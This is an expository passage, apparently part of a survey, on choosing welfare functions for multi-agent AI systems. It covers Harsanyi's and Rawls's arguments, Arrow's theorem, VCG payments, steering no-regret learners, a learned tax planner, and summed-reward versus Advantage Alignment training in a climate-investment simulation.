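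### Whether the sum adds up welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. VNM utilities describe how a person ranks lotteries. Suppose a cautious person is indifferent between a well-being of 1 for certain and an even chance of 4 or 0. The square root of well-being is a VNM utility that fits this choice, since ½ × √4 = 1. For two such people, well-being levels of (4, 0) and (1, 1) both have a VNM total of 2, although total well-being is 4 for the first and 2 for the second. A sum of VNM utilities can therefore differ from a sum of well-being, and Sen and Weymark say that Harsanyi gave no reason to treat the two as the same.

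Harsanyi thought Sen was quibbling over names. He replied that if a society ought to maximise a weighted sum of VNM utilities, refusing to call those numbers welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point but was still right. She compares well-being to the size of cubic packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. In her view, talk about well-being before decision theory was similarly vague about amounts, and Harsanyi was entitled to settle on one precise meaning.

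If Greaves is right, the dispute doesn't affect which joint policy a designer should choose, as long as the utilities come from choices between lotteries. But the theorem doesn't support adding up satisfaction ratings from a survey, because people may not rank lotteries by expected rating.

### The missing weights

Greaves concedes another objection, that the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the first two agents have a weight of 1 and the third has a weight of w, A scores 18 + w, B scores 14 + 3w and C scores 8 + 4w. A is best if w is below 2, B if w is between 2 and 6, and C if w is above 6. A designer can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions and still choose any of the three outcomes.

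Requiring equal weights is not enough to single out a welfare function. Multiplying a person's VNM utilities by 5 gives numbers that represent the same choices, so equal weights have no definite meaning until someone puts different people's utilities on a common scale.

Harsanyi's second argument for the sum is meant to justify equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming any member of society, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. An observer who obeys expected utility theory ranks outcomes by average utility. But to calculate this average, the observer must know how one person's gain compares with another's loss, so the argument also relies on comparisons between people.

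### Arrow's theorem and comparisons between people

A designer might hope to avoid such comparisons by using only each person's ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits what can be done in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives four conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a social one:

- It works for any coherent individual rankings.
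- If everyone prefers x to y, so does society.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences society always follows.
- The social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x and y, not on their views about other options.

Except in the simplest cases, no procedure meets all four. Majority voting, for instance, may not produce a ranking. If three people rank x, y and z in the orders xyz, yzx and zxy, two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z and two prefer z to x.

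Arrow's result depends on limiting the procedure to rankings. Multiplying the third agent's utilities by 5 changes the outcome with the highest sum from A to B, but the agent still ranks C first, B second and A last, so a procedure that uses only rankings must treat both cases the same. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award notes that earlier social choice theory assumed only rankings, which kept it from addressing inequality in any worthwhile way. Sen worked out which rules become possible when different kinds of comparison are allowed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)*, these include ranking outcomes by the position of the worst-off. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information about well-being the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem.

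The functions from the previous section need different kinds of information:

| | What a designer has to know | Changes that leave the ranking alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | How one person's gain compares with another's loss | A common change of unit, and a different constant added for each person |
| **Minimum** | Who is worse off than whom | Any increasing transformation, if it is the same for everyone |
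| **Gini** | Both of the above | A common change of unit and a common added constant |
| **Product** | Where each person's zero is | A different change of unit for each person |

The product thus needs no comparison of units, but somebody has to choose each person's zero point. A natural choice from bargaining theory is the payoff each person gets if they fail to agree. In an overview of welfare functions for two agents, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, write the Nash product as (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where dᵢ is agent i's payoff without an agreement. Adding a constant to an agent's utility then leaves the product unchanged, because the same constant is added to dᵢ. But when larger payoffs become available, maximising this product can leave one agent worse off than before, which doesn't happen with the egalitarian minimum.

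### Who sets the scale of a reward

For artificial agents, the scale of utility is often just a number in a program. If an agent maximises expected return, doubling its rewards leaves its best policy unchanged, so observers can't infer the right scale from its behaviour. But doubling the rewards also doubles the agent's influence on the sum of utilities. Two reward functions that differ only in scale, and so are equivalent for the agent, can therefore lead a utilitarian designer to choose different outcomes.

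The same problem arises when a system learns rewards from people's choices. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups and three options. The first group values the options at 1, ½ and 0, and the second values them at 0, ½ and 1. If a learner pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, every pair of options ties, and the learner cannot identify the middle option as a compromise. If it learns each group's rewards separately, maximizing either the product or the minimum of the two groups' rewards selects the middle option, while the sum is 1 for all three.

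If the second group's numbers are doubled, the product and the minimum still select the middle option, but the sum selects the second group's favourite. A designer could prevent this by rescaling every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but that also compares people, because it would treat the most that an ambulance can lose at a red light as equal to the most that a Sunday driver can lose. Zhong and colleagues take the groups' weights as given, and Rosenfeld and Xu leave the choice of weights to a social planner who represents society's preferences.

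### The worst-off and the separateness of persons

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also asked what people would choose without knowing who they were going to be. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being any of the three agents and so expects 6.33 from A, 5.67 from B and 4 from C. Rawls thought that people in this position would have no basis for assigning probabilities, and that they would have to live with their choice for life, possibly at the bottom of society. He concluded that they would make the worst position as good as possible, which would lead them to C. Rawls applied this principle to goods such as income and opportunity, so a designer who maximises the minimum utility is using his argument for a different purpose.

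Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by the maximin rule. Someone choosing between a dull job in New York and a good one in Chicago would have to take the dull one, because the flight to Chicago might crash. The rule also ranks utilities of (4, 4, 4) above (1000, 1000, 3.9). Rawls answered that he meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions. His reasons therefore apply most strongly to a system that fixes people's prospects permanently, and only weakly to traffic lights, where the driver who waits today may go first tomorrow.

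Rawls had a separate objection to adding up utilities, that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A commuter who gets up early to have a free evening both makes the sacrifice and enjoys the benefit. But when a designer replaces B with A, the first agent gains 4 and the third loses 2, and the first agent's larger gain does not compensate the third.

A defender of Harsanyi can reply that his theorem does not merge people into one, because it begins with a separate ranking for each person and requires only that society follow those rankings when they agree. Other welfare functions also impose uncompensated losses. Replacing B with C, for example, takes 6 from two agents to give the third 1. The separateness of persons is a better argument for limiting what a group may take from any one member than for a particular welfare function. A designer could, for example,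 guarantee every agent at least 3 and maximise the sum within that limit, which would select B.

### When agents favour different welfare functions

Since none of these arguments is decisive, reasonable designers may choose different welfare functions, and their agents may then have to deal with one another. Stastny and colleagues study two parties that train agents separately, as two companies might train negotiating programs. One of their games is a lopsided version of the battle of the sexes, with a choice between Bach and Stravinsky:

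| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The sum of payoffs is higher for Bach (5) than for Stravinsky (4), but the minimum is higher for Stravinsky (2) than for Bach (1). The Nash product is highest for a jointly observed coin flip between the two concerts, which gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. If the row agent chooses by the sum and the column agent by the minimum, they go to different concerts and both get 0. Both welfare functions rank this outcome last, even though each agent is trying to do what is best for the pair.

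Welfare functions can still rule out unreasonable demands. If the payoffs at the two meeting points were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would favour the second, so an agent that insisted on it could not claim to be acting on principle. If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin flip between them would be acceptable under every impartial function. Disagreement on principle arises when the game is asymmetric and different welfare functions favour different options.

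Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning methods. One is a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a given welfare function and a punishment policy for partners who defect. In the other, an agent anticipates its opponent's next learning step and has no explicit welfare function. They scored each pair using whichever welfare function gave it the highest score, so that no pair lost points merely for its choice of function.

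In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, separately trained agents usually cooperated when they met. In the repeated concert game and a lopsided version of the coin game, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, even if they followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the coin game, some tit-for-tat agents mistook a partner's different standard of fairness for defection and punished it.

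Stastny and colleagues found that the tit-for-tat agents did better when each had a set of acceptable welfare functions and could draw a new one whenever its partner seemed to be following another. In the concert game, coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets had no function in common. But a partner can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts both the sum and a function that penalises inequality will end up following the latter if its partner accepts nothing else. Each designer therefore has a reason to limit which functions their own agent accepts, and if both do so, their agents may fail to coordinate.

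### Letting people vote

Another way to choose between welfare functions is to ask the people affected. Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had people play an investment game in groups of four. One player received 10 coins a round, and the others often received fewer. Players decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a mechanism paid it out. One mechanism divided the fund in proportion to the number of coins each player had put in, another divided it equally, and a third divided it in proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player had put in.

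Suppose the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The first three put in half of theirs, and the last puts in nothing. The fund grows from 7 coins to 11.2. Payment by coins returns 8, 1.6, 1.6 and 0. Equal payment gives 2.8 to everyone, including the player who contributed nothing. Payment by share gives 3.73 to each contributor and nothing to the fourth player.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a mechanism that would win votes. New groups played under this mechanism and one of three rivals, then voted for whichever they preferred. The learned mechanism won a majority against each rival. It largely compensated for unequal starting positions but paid little to players who contributed only a small share of what they had.

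A vote between two mechanisms avoids the cycles that can arise with three or more, but it ignores how strongly people feel. In the unequal groups, three of the four players started poorer, so a mechanism could win by pleasing them at the fourth player's expense. The experiment therefore shows which mechanism most players preferred, but a designer still needs an argument for letting the majority decide. In a later experiment on sharing a common resource, Koster and colleagues (2025) trained a mechanism to maximise the players' total return instead of votes. Players preferred a simpler mechanism that imitated it and was easier to explain.

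### Agreeing on the sum but not on the future

People who agree to maximise the sum of their utilities can still differ in how much they care about the future. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel together. It earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once, at a cost of $1 million each in that year, and then earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice values each year at two thirds of the year before it, and Bob at one third. Their discounted earnings, in millions, depend on how long they wait:

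| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | **14.11** |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to, although they receive identical payments. The sum is highest if they wait exactly two years. A manager who doesn't keep track of the year can't carry out this plan, but could expand with probability ¼ each year. The total would then be 13.67, which is better than always or never expanding but worse than waiting two years.

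Bahmani and colleagues prove that the best shared strategy needs only the current state and a count of the steps so far, with no randomness. After a limited number of steps, it does whatever is best for the most patient person, with the next most patient breaking ties. This happens because more patient people gain weight relative to the others over time. Alice is more patient than Bob, and her weight relative to his doubles every year, so a dollar for her counts 1,024 times as much as a dollar for him after ten years, although the two had equal weights at the start. An algorithm can find this strategy in polynomial time unless some discount factors are extremely close together. Finding the best strategy that ignores the step count is NP-hard.

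The owners also have to stick to the plan. If they recalculate after a year, counting that year as the new starting point, the best plan is again to wait two years, because the hotel is in the same state as before. Owners who recalculate every year will never expand, and their total, judged from the start, will be 13.50 instead of 14.11.

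## Payments that align self-interest with welfare

Self-interested agents won't necessarily maximise the welfare function a designer chooses. The designer can give them a reason to by changing their payoffs, for instance by charging each agent for the harm its choices do to the others. Mechanism design studies how to set such payments.

*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) describes the standard problem, in which a group has to choose one outcome from a list. Agent i values outcome o at vᵢ(o), in money, and nobody else knows this number. The agents report their valuations, truthfully or not. A **mechanism** consists of two rules, one that picks an outcome from the reports and one that sets each agent's payment. An agent that pays t for outcome o has a utility of vᵢ(o) − t. A mechanism is **truthful** if no agent can gain by misreporting its valuation, whatever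 the others report.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

Suppose three agents have to choose between two plans, which they value as follows:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan X** | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| **Plan Y** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule picks the plan with the highest reported total, which is X if everyone tells the truth. Each agent then pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total for the others. Without agent 1, the rule would have picked Y, which is worth 8 to the other two agents, whereas X is worth 3 to them. Agent 1 therefore pays the difference of 5, which leaves it with 1. X would still have won without agent 2 (by 6 to 4) or without agent 3 (by 9 to 4), so agents 2 and 3 pay nothing.

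Agent 3 prefers Y and can get it by reporting a value of 6 instead of 4. Y then wins 10 to 9. But the other two agents get 4 from Y and would have got 9 from X, so agent 3 pays the difference, 5, for an outcome worth 4 to it. Agent 2 also prefers Y and could get it by reporting that X is worth nothing. It would then pay 2 and be left with 2, whereas reporting truthfully leaves it with 3.

To see why the truth is always best, let wⱼ be agent j's report and o the chosen outcome. Agent i's utility is

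vᵢ(o) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(o) − max over o′ of Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(o′)

The last term does not depend on agent i's report. The first two terms add up to the group's welfare, calculated from agent i's real valuation and the others' reports. If agent i tells the truth, the rule maximises this sum, so a lie can only leave the sum unchanged or lower it. In effect, the payments make the group's welfare each agent's own objective.

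When a single item is for sale, the VCG rule gives it to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Economists call this a second-price or Vickrey auction.

### What the rule requires

Rădulescu and colleagues note that such mechanisms typically require optimal or near-optimal joint policies and agents that can state their preferences exactly. Both are hard to obtain in multi-agent learning, where a designer usually has only the best joint policy that training has found so far.

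Nisan and Ronen give an example of how payments can fail when the outcome isn't optimal. Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. A faulty algorithm gives the item to the second-highest bidder at the price of the third-highest bid. If everyone is truthful, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice can then win by bidding just below Bob, after which Bob wants to bid below Alice, and so on. No bid is best in all circumstances, and Nisan and Ronen call the result "highly unpredictable". A designer who uses payments because self-interested agents are unpredictable may therefore still face that problem.

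Finding the best allocation is NP-hard in combinatorial auctions, which sell many items at once, so a designer may use an approximate allocation and calculate VCG payments from it. Nisan and Ronen prove that if such a mechanism is still truthful, it must sometimes fail to give an item to the only agent that wants it. As a partial remedy, they let each agent propose alternative reports for the algorithm to try. An agent's only reason to lie under these payments is to help the algorithm find a better outcome, and it can now do this without lying.

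Having to specify exact preferences is less of a problem when utilities are linear in the objectives. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a tender for road maintenance in which contractors know their own costs and the road authority also cares about traffic delays. Contractors do best by reporting their costs truthfully whatever weight the authority puts on delays, so the authority can look at the possible plans before choosing the weight. This doesn't help someone who cannot put their preferences into numbers at all, like the patient choosing a treatment.

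The VCG rule also measures everyone's utility in money. If agent 1 is rich, it may be willing to pay 6 for a benefit, while a poorer agent who values it just as much could pay only 2. If that poorer agent had been in agent 1's place and reported 2, Y would have won by 8 to 5. The rule therefore compares people's utility by their willingness to pay, which a designer may have no moral reason to accept.

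Payments cannot implement every welfare function. Nisan and Ronen cite a theorem that if agents may have any valuations at all, a truthful mechanism must maximise a weighted sum of them, possibly with a fixed bonus for each outcome. The egalitarian minimum, for example, cannot be implemented. Of the earlier outcomes B = (8, 6, 3) and C = (4, 4, 4), it selects C, but it would select B if agent 1 valued B at 3 and C at 2. Agent 1's price for each outcome can depend only on the others' reports, because otherwise agent 1 would choose whichever report got it that outcome at the lowest price. With values of 8 and 4, agent 1 will lie to get B unless B costs at least 4 more than C. With values of 3 and 2, it will lie to get C unless B costs at most 1 more than C, so no prices can prevent both lies.

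In the example with two plans, agent 1's payment of 5 has to leave the group. If the designer destroys it, the three agents end up with a total utility of 4, compared with 8 if they had adopted Y without payments. If the designer divides it equally among them, truthful reporting is no longer the best strategy. Agent 3 could report 4.9 for Y, and Y would still lose, but agent 1 would pay 5.9 and agent 3's share would rise from 1.67 to 1.97.

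Truthfulness also protects only against agents that lie separately. If agents 2 and 3 both report 10 for Y, Y wins and neither pays anything, because Y would still win if only one of their reports were removed. Both are better off than under X, and the total falls from 9 to 8.

### Two impossibility theorems

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits how far a designer can avoid these problems by doing without money. It covers rules that pick one outcome from the agents' rankings without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win, agents may have any ranking, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, such a rule must always pick one particular agent's favourite. Truthful voting therefore cannot replace payments in general. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting is truthful. But a majority would choose Y over X, because votes do not record how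 much agent 1 loses.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns mechanisms that do use money. A seller owns an item that a buyer may want, and each knows only their own valuation. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, and every value in each range is possible, no mechanism can meet all four of these conditions:

- The item always ends up with whoever values it more.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
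- Nobody has to subsidise the trade.
- Telling the truth is each side's best response to the other's truthfulness.

The VCG rule violates the no-subsidy condition. If the buyer values the item at 8 and the seller at 5, the buyer pays 5, which is what the seller gives up, and the seller receives 8, which is what the buyer gains, so someone else has to provide the other 3. The theorem shows that no payment rule can avoid the subsidy and still meet the other three conditions. A designer must therefore find outside money, compel agents to take part, or accept that some worthwhile trades won't happen. The loss shrinks towards zero in markets with many buyers and sellers, but gets worse in large groups that have to make a shared decision, such as choosing between plans X and Y.

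### Agents that learn what to report

In a truthful mechanism, agents do best by reporting their true values, but learning agents may not discover this. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) cites earlier work showing that no-regret learners in second-price auctions don't converge to truthful bids. Suppose one bidder values the item at 10 and bids 10, and another values it at 6. The second bidder loses whether it bids 6 or 1, so it has no regret about bidding 1. The winner then pays 1 instead of the 6 it would pay if both were truthful.

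Payments can still work well with learners when the designer knows how they learn. Rădulescu and colleagues describe road tolls based on the extra cost each driver imposes on others. If all drivers use a learning method built around these tolls, they converge to the best outcome for the whole network, even if they value time and money differently.

A designer can also offer an incentive other than money. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a mediator decides which agent moves first at each step. In a version of the battle of the sexes where two agents choose between a film and a ballet, the leader commits to its favourite and receives 2, while the other follows and receives 1. Taking turns as leader gives both agents the same total over an even number of rounds. The mediator tracks past rewards and can reward agents with another turn as leader,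 which gives selfish agents a reason to act fairly when they lead.

### Steering learners with small payments

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, ask how little a mediator can pay to move learners from a bad equilibrium to a good one. The mediator knows the game and assumes only that the learners have vanishing regret. After each round, it sees what they did and can pay them but not fine them.

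For payoffs between 0 and 1 and a target equilibrium in pure strategies, the rule is simple. An agent that plays its part in the target gets a small bonus α. If any other agent departs from the target, it also gets 1 as compensation. In a stag hunt where a joint stag is worth 1 to each hunter, a hare 0.5 and hunting stag alone 0, a bonus of 0.1 gives each hunter:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
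|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1 + 0.1 | 0 + 1.1 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Hunting stag is now better whatever the other hunter does, so no-regret learners end up doing it. Once they do, the mediator pays each of them only 0.1.

The bonus α can shrink as the number of rounds grows. An agent loses at least α in every round in which it departs from the target, so an agent with average regret r can depart in at most a fraction r/α of the rounds. The mediator pays each agent α for complying and about 1 when another agent departs. Setting α close to √r keeps both payments small on average. For two agents whose total regret after T rounds is at most √T, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues limits each agent's average payment to about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.06 after 100 million. The average payment goes to zero, although the limit on total payments keeps rising.

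A fixed total budget isn't enough to keep learners away from a bad equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues describe learners who stay at the bad equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium after the promised payments, and otherwise briefly switch to something that earns them more than half a unit in payments. A budget of B can pay for fewer than 2B such switches. After that, the learners stay at the bad equilibrium for good, with no regret.

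The target also has to be an equilibrium, or the mediator can never stop paying. To sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to pay each agent more than 2 in every round, because an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. The two payments together would exceed the 4 that cooperation adds to the agents' total.

Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves agents actually make. Zhang and colleagues construct a stag hunt with n hunters in which the mediator can safely reward a hunter for switching to stag only in situations that arise about 1/n as often as those where the hunter gains by hunting hare. The reward must then exceed about n/2, so no fixed limit on payments per round works for every game. If the limit grows over time, steering is possible but slow. Cutting the error bound to a tenth takes about 100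 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many in one-step games.

A mediator that can also recommend actions can steer learners to correlated equilibria, such as the one in the game of chicken with a total payoff of 10.5. It can work out which equilibrium is best while it steers them. This gives a designer a fairly practical way to choose among equilibria, provided the best one is good enough.

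### When learners pay one another

Agents may not need a designer to pay them. Kolumbus and colleagues study a setting where the agents' owners fund all the payments. Each owner lets a no-regret agent play for them and decides in advance how much it will pay the other agents after each joint action.

Suppose both commuters put a weight of 0.7 on cost and have learned to take the train, which is worth −12.5 to each, although a shared taxi is worth −10. X can promise to pay Y slightly more than 4.5 whenever Y takes a taxi alone. Y then does better in a taxi whatever X does, so Y learns to take one and X learns to join. In the long run X pays nothing, because Y no longer rides alone. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that whenever the welfare optimum is an equilibrium and learning without payments does not reach it, at least one owner can gain by bringing it about in this way.

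If the optimum isn't an equilibrium, an owner has to keep paying. Let x be how the agents play without payments and y* the welfare optimum. Owner i gains by inducing y* exactly when

W(y*) − W(x) > Σⱼ≠ᵢ [ best payoff j could get against y* − j's payoff under x ]

In the prisoner's dilemma, the left side is 6 − 2 = 4. The right side is also 4, because the column agent could get 5 by defecting against a cooperator and now gets 1. The row agent's owner would therefore only break even by paying for mutual cooperation. It does much better by letting its own agent defect and paying the column agent slightly more than 1 to cooperate. The row agent then keeps almost 4, and both agents gain. The total rises from 2 to 5, short of the 6 from mutual cooperation, and nearly all of the gain goes to the row agent.

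Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if nobody wants to start making payments, and they find that many games are not stable. One reason is that no-regret learners can settle on any coarse correlated equilibrium. If one of these equilibria has lower welfare than the best pure equilibrium, for some learners, an owner gains by paying to reach the pure equilibrium.

Payments also let an owner control its own agent. In the game of Shoham and colleagues, a no-regret row agent learns to play Down and gets 2, although it would get 3 by always playing Up. Its owner can make it pay a large sum whenever it plays Down. The agent then learns to play Up and soon stops playing Down, so it pays almost nothing in penalties.

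When two owners play this payment game, neither is worse off in equilibrium than without payments, because either could cancel the other's payments by returning them. Third parties don't have this protection. In a second-price auction, the bidder with the highest value can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero. The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, but the seller gets almost nothing. In a first-price auction with two bidders, where the winner pays its own bid, the seller's revenue falls by more than half. The weaker bidder also sometimes wins, which wastes up to about 9% of the possible welfare. A designer therefore can't assume that a truthful mechanism stays truthful when the agents can also trade outside it.

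### Learning a tax policy

The payments so far follow formulas. A designer can also train a second learner to set them, as Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, did for income tax. Their simulated economy has four or ten agents that gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. An agent with C coins that has done an amount L of labour has a utility of

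(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L, with η = 0.23

so each extra coin is worth a little less than the one before. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets, and the agents share the revenue equally. The planner sees incomes but not skills.

Zheng and colleagues trained the planner on two welfare functions. One is a sum of the agents' utilities, with larger weights for poorer agents. The other is the total number of coins multiplied by a measure of equality that runs from 0 to 1. This product is a Gini function of the agents' coins. With four agents, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0 from poorest to richest, so an extra coin for the richest agent adds nothing to welfare. This second function also does not account for how hard the agents work.

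Because the agents and the planner learn at the same time, each side's best policy keeps changing. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by first training the agents without taxes, then exposing them to nearly random tax rates. By the time the planner began to optimise, the agents had learned to respond to a wide range of taxes.

They compared the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the income distribution and from how strongly incomes respond to taxes. In a one-step economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same rates. In the larger simulation, it improved on the formula by these amounts:

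| | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Weighted sum of utilities** | 8% | 2% |
| **Equality × total coins** | 12% | 8.6% |

The formula does worse here partly because it assumes that agents don't affect one another. When the planner raised the tax on high incomes, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell and the poorest agents earned less. The standard statistical estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value near 3.

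With four agents, the learned tax was highest on middle incomes of 39 to 160 coins and lower on incomes just below and just above that range. High earners exploited this by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. The planner still achieved its welfare gains.

The results also depend on the welfare function. The Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal tax on the weighted sum of utilities, but often lost to it on equality times total coins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the learned tax's ranking also depends on the welfare function, and that it holds only if people respond in ways that the simulation includes. The simulated agents can't hide income or move abroad, for example. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) notes that the simulation also leaves out human behavioural factors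 and personal interactions. Zheng and colleagues say that the taxes are not ready for use in a real economy.

The learned planner may also have been more elaborate than its task required. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) re-evaluated methods of this kind and found that choosing one fixed set of tax rates was enough in the simulations that existed then. Later simulations are more detailed. In *LLM Economist* (2025), one language model simulates 100 workers whose skills follow US census data, and another acts as the tax planner. The census data makes the workers' circumstances more realistic, but their responses to a tax may still differ from those of real people.

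## Training agents towards welfare

A designer who trains the agents can choose their objectives instead of using payments to work around them. The simplest choice is to reward every agent with the sum of all the agents' rewards. No agent can then gain at the group's expense, and the joint policy with the highest total is always a Nash equilibrium. Worse equilibria can also exist. For example, commuters who share this objective can still be stuck taking the train if none of them can raise the total by switching alone.

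### Summed rewards and credit assignment

Learning methods such as PPO make an action more likely if the result was better than expected. A critic predicts the result, and the action's advantage is the actual result minus this prediction. With summed rewards, an agent's advantage depends on everyone's rewards, so the agent has to work out how much of the result its own action caused, which is called the credit-assignment problem.

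Learning from the total reward gets harder as the group grows. Suppose an agent's choice changes the total by 1, and each agent's reward also fluctuates randomly and independently with a variance of 1. With ten agents, the total has a variance of 10, so the agent needs ten times as many episodes to measure its own effect as it would if only one reward fluctuated. The agent can also become more likely to wander aimlessly if the others happen to do well while it is wandering.

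### Companies and investors in a changing climate

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, tested summed rewards in InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate change. Each year, every company decides what share of its capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and every investor chooses which companies to fund. Extreme heat, heavy rain and drought each strike in year t with probability

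P = μt / (1 + λU) + P₀

where U is everything the companies have spent on mitigation so far, λ is how effective that spending is, and μ and P₀ are constants. Each event destroys part of every company's capital, so all companies benefit from what one of them spends.

Whether this is a social dilemma depends on λ. If λ is very small, mitigation is a waste of money even for the group, and if it is very large, a company gains by paying for mitigation on its own. In a simplified version of the simulation, Duque and colleagues prove that there is a range in between where the group gains from a company's spending but the company loses.

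The simulation's original λ did not seem to be in this range. Its creators had set λ so that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would take $2.3 trillion of mitigation a year. At that value, final wealth was about the same whether the investors cared only about profit or almost only about companies' environmental scores. Duque and colleagues therefore multiplied λ by 70, which made the difference in final wealth clear.

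Duque and colleagues measured welfare as the companies' capital plus the investors' cash at the end of the simulation. In the standard setting of five companies and three investors, agents trained on summed rewards always ended up at an inferior outcome. The researchers then varied the group from one company and one investor to five of each, with the same starting capital and ten runs per size. Summed rewards worked up to two companies and two investors, but with more than four agents the total fell short. Giving the critic information about all the agents during training did not solve the problem. The researchers suspect that credit assignment is the cause, but they did not test this separately.

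### Advantage Alignment

In the same tests, a method called Advantage Alignment kept reaching high total wealth with up to ten agents. It belongs to a family of methods known as opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account that the others are learning too. Each agent keeps its own reward but replaces its advantage Aᵢ with

Aᵢ*(t) = Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [ Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aᵢ(k) ] Aⱼ(t)

The square brackets contain the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones counting for less. The rule favours actions that also benefit the others if this sum is positive, meaning that the agent has been doing better than it expected, and actions that harm them if it is negative. The parameter β sets the strength of this effect.

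Duque and colleagues used β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 in this rule, so βγ is 0.18. Suppose an agent's past advantages add up to 5, and it takes an action with an advantage of −1 for itself and 2 for each of two other agents. Its adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.18 × 5 × 4 = 2.6, so the action becomes more likely despite the agent's own loss. If the past advantages add up to −5 instead, the adjusted advantage is −4.6, and the agent avoids the action more strongly than a purely selfish learner would.

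To explain why this leads to cooperation, Duque and colleagues split the sum in brackets into its average, b, and the deviations from that average. The part that depends on b is

Aᵢ(t) + βγb Σⱼ≠ᵢ Aⱼ(t)

If βγb were 1, this would be the advantage under summed rewards. When the critic is accurate, b is zero, because results are on average neither better nor worse than expected. But while the agents are improving, the critic's estimates lag behind their performance and are too low. This makes b positive, so the agents put some weight on one another's gains early in training, when they might otherwise settle into selfish habits. The weight shrinks as the estimates catch up.

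If this explanation is right, Advantage Alignment is partly a form of summed-reward training, the method it outperformed. The explanation can account for the results only if a small, temporary weight on the other agents' rewards works better than a full, permanent one. That is plausible, since a smaller weight adds less noise from those rewards, but Duque and colleagues report no experiment that removes the effect to see whether cooperation fails.

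The comparison was also uneven. With Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one policy network and all investors shared another, so there were only two policies to train regardless of the number of agents. The agents with summed rewards each had their own network. Duque and colleagues chose this setup because sharing made Advantage Alignment more stable and ordinary PPO worse, but it means the methods in the test of group size differed in network sharing as well as in learning rule. They also compared Advantage Alignment only with two versions of PPO, not with methods designed to solve credit assignment.

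The company agents trained with Advantage Alignment spent less on mitigation in total than any of the PPO agents in the main comparison, including the selfish ones. They still cut the chance of at least one event in the final year to 0.48, the lowest the simulation allows, by spending only when the risk was rising. The PPO agents spent erratically throughout. The gain therefore seems to come largely from better timing and coordination, whereas the usual worry in a social dilemma is that selfish agents will contribute too little.

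### Social preferences

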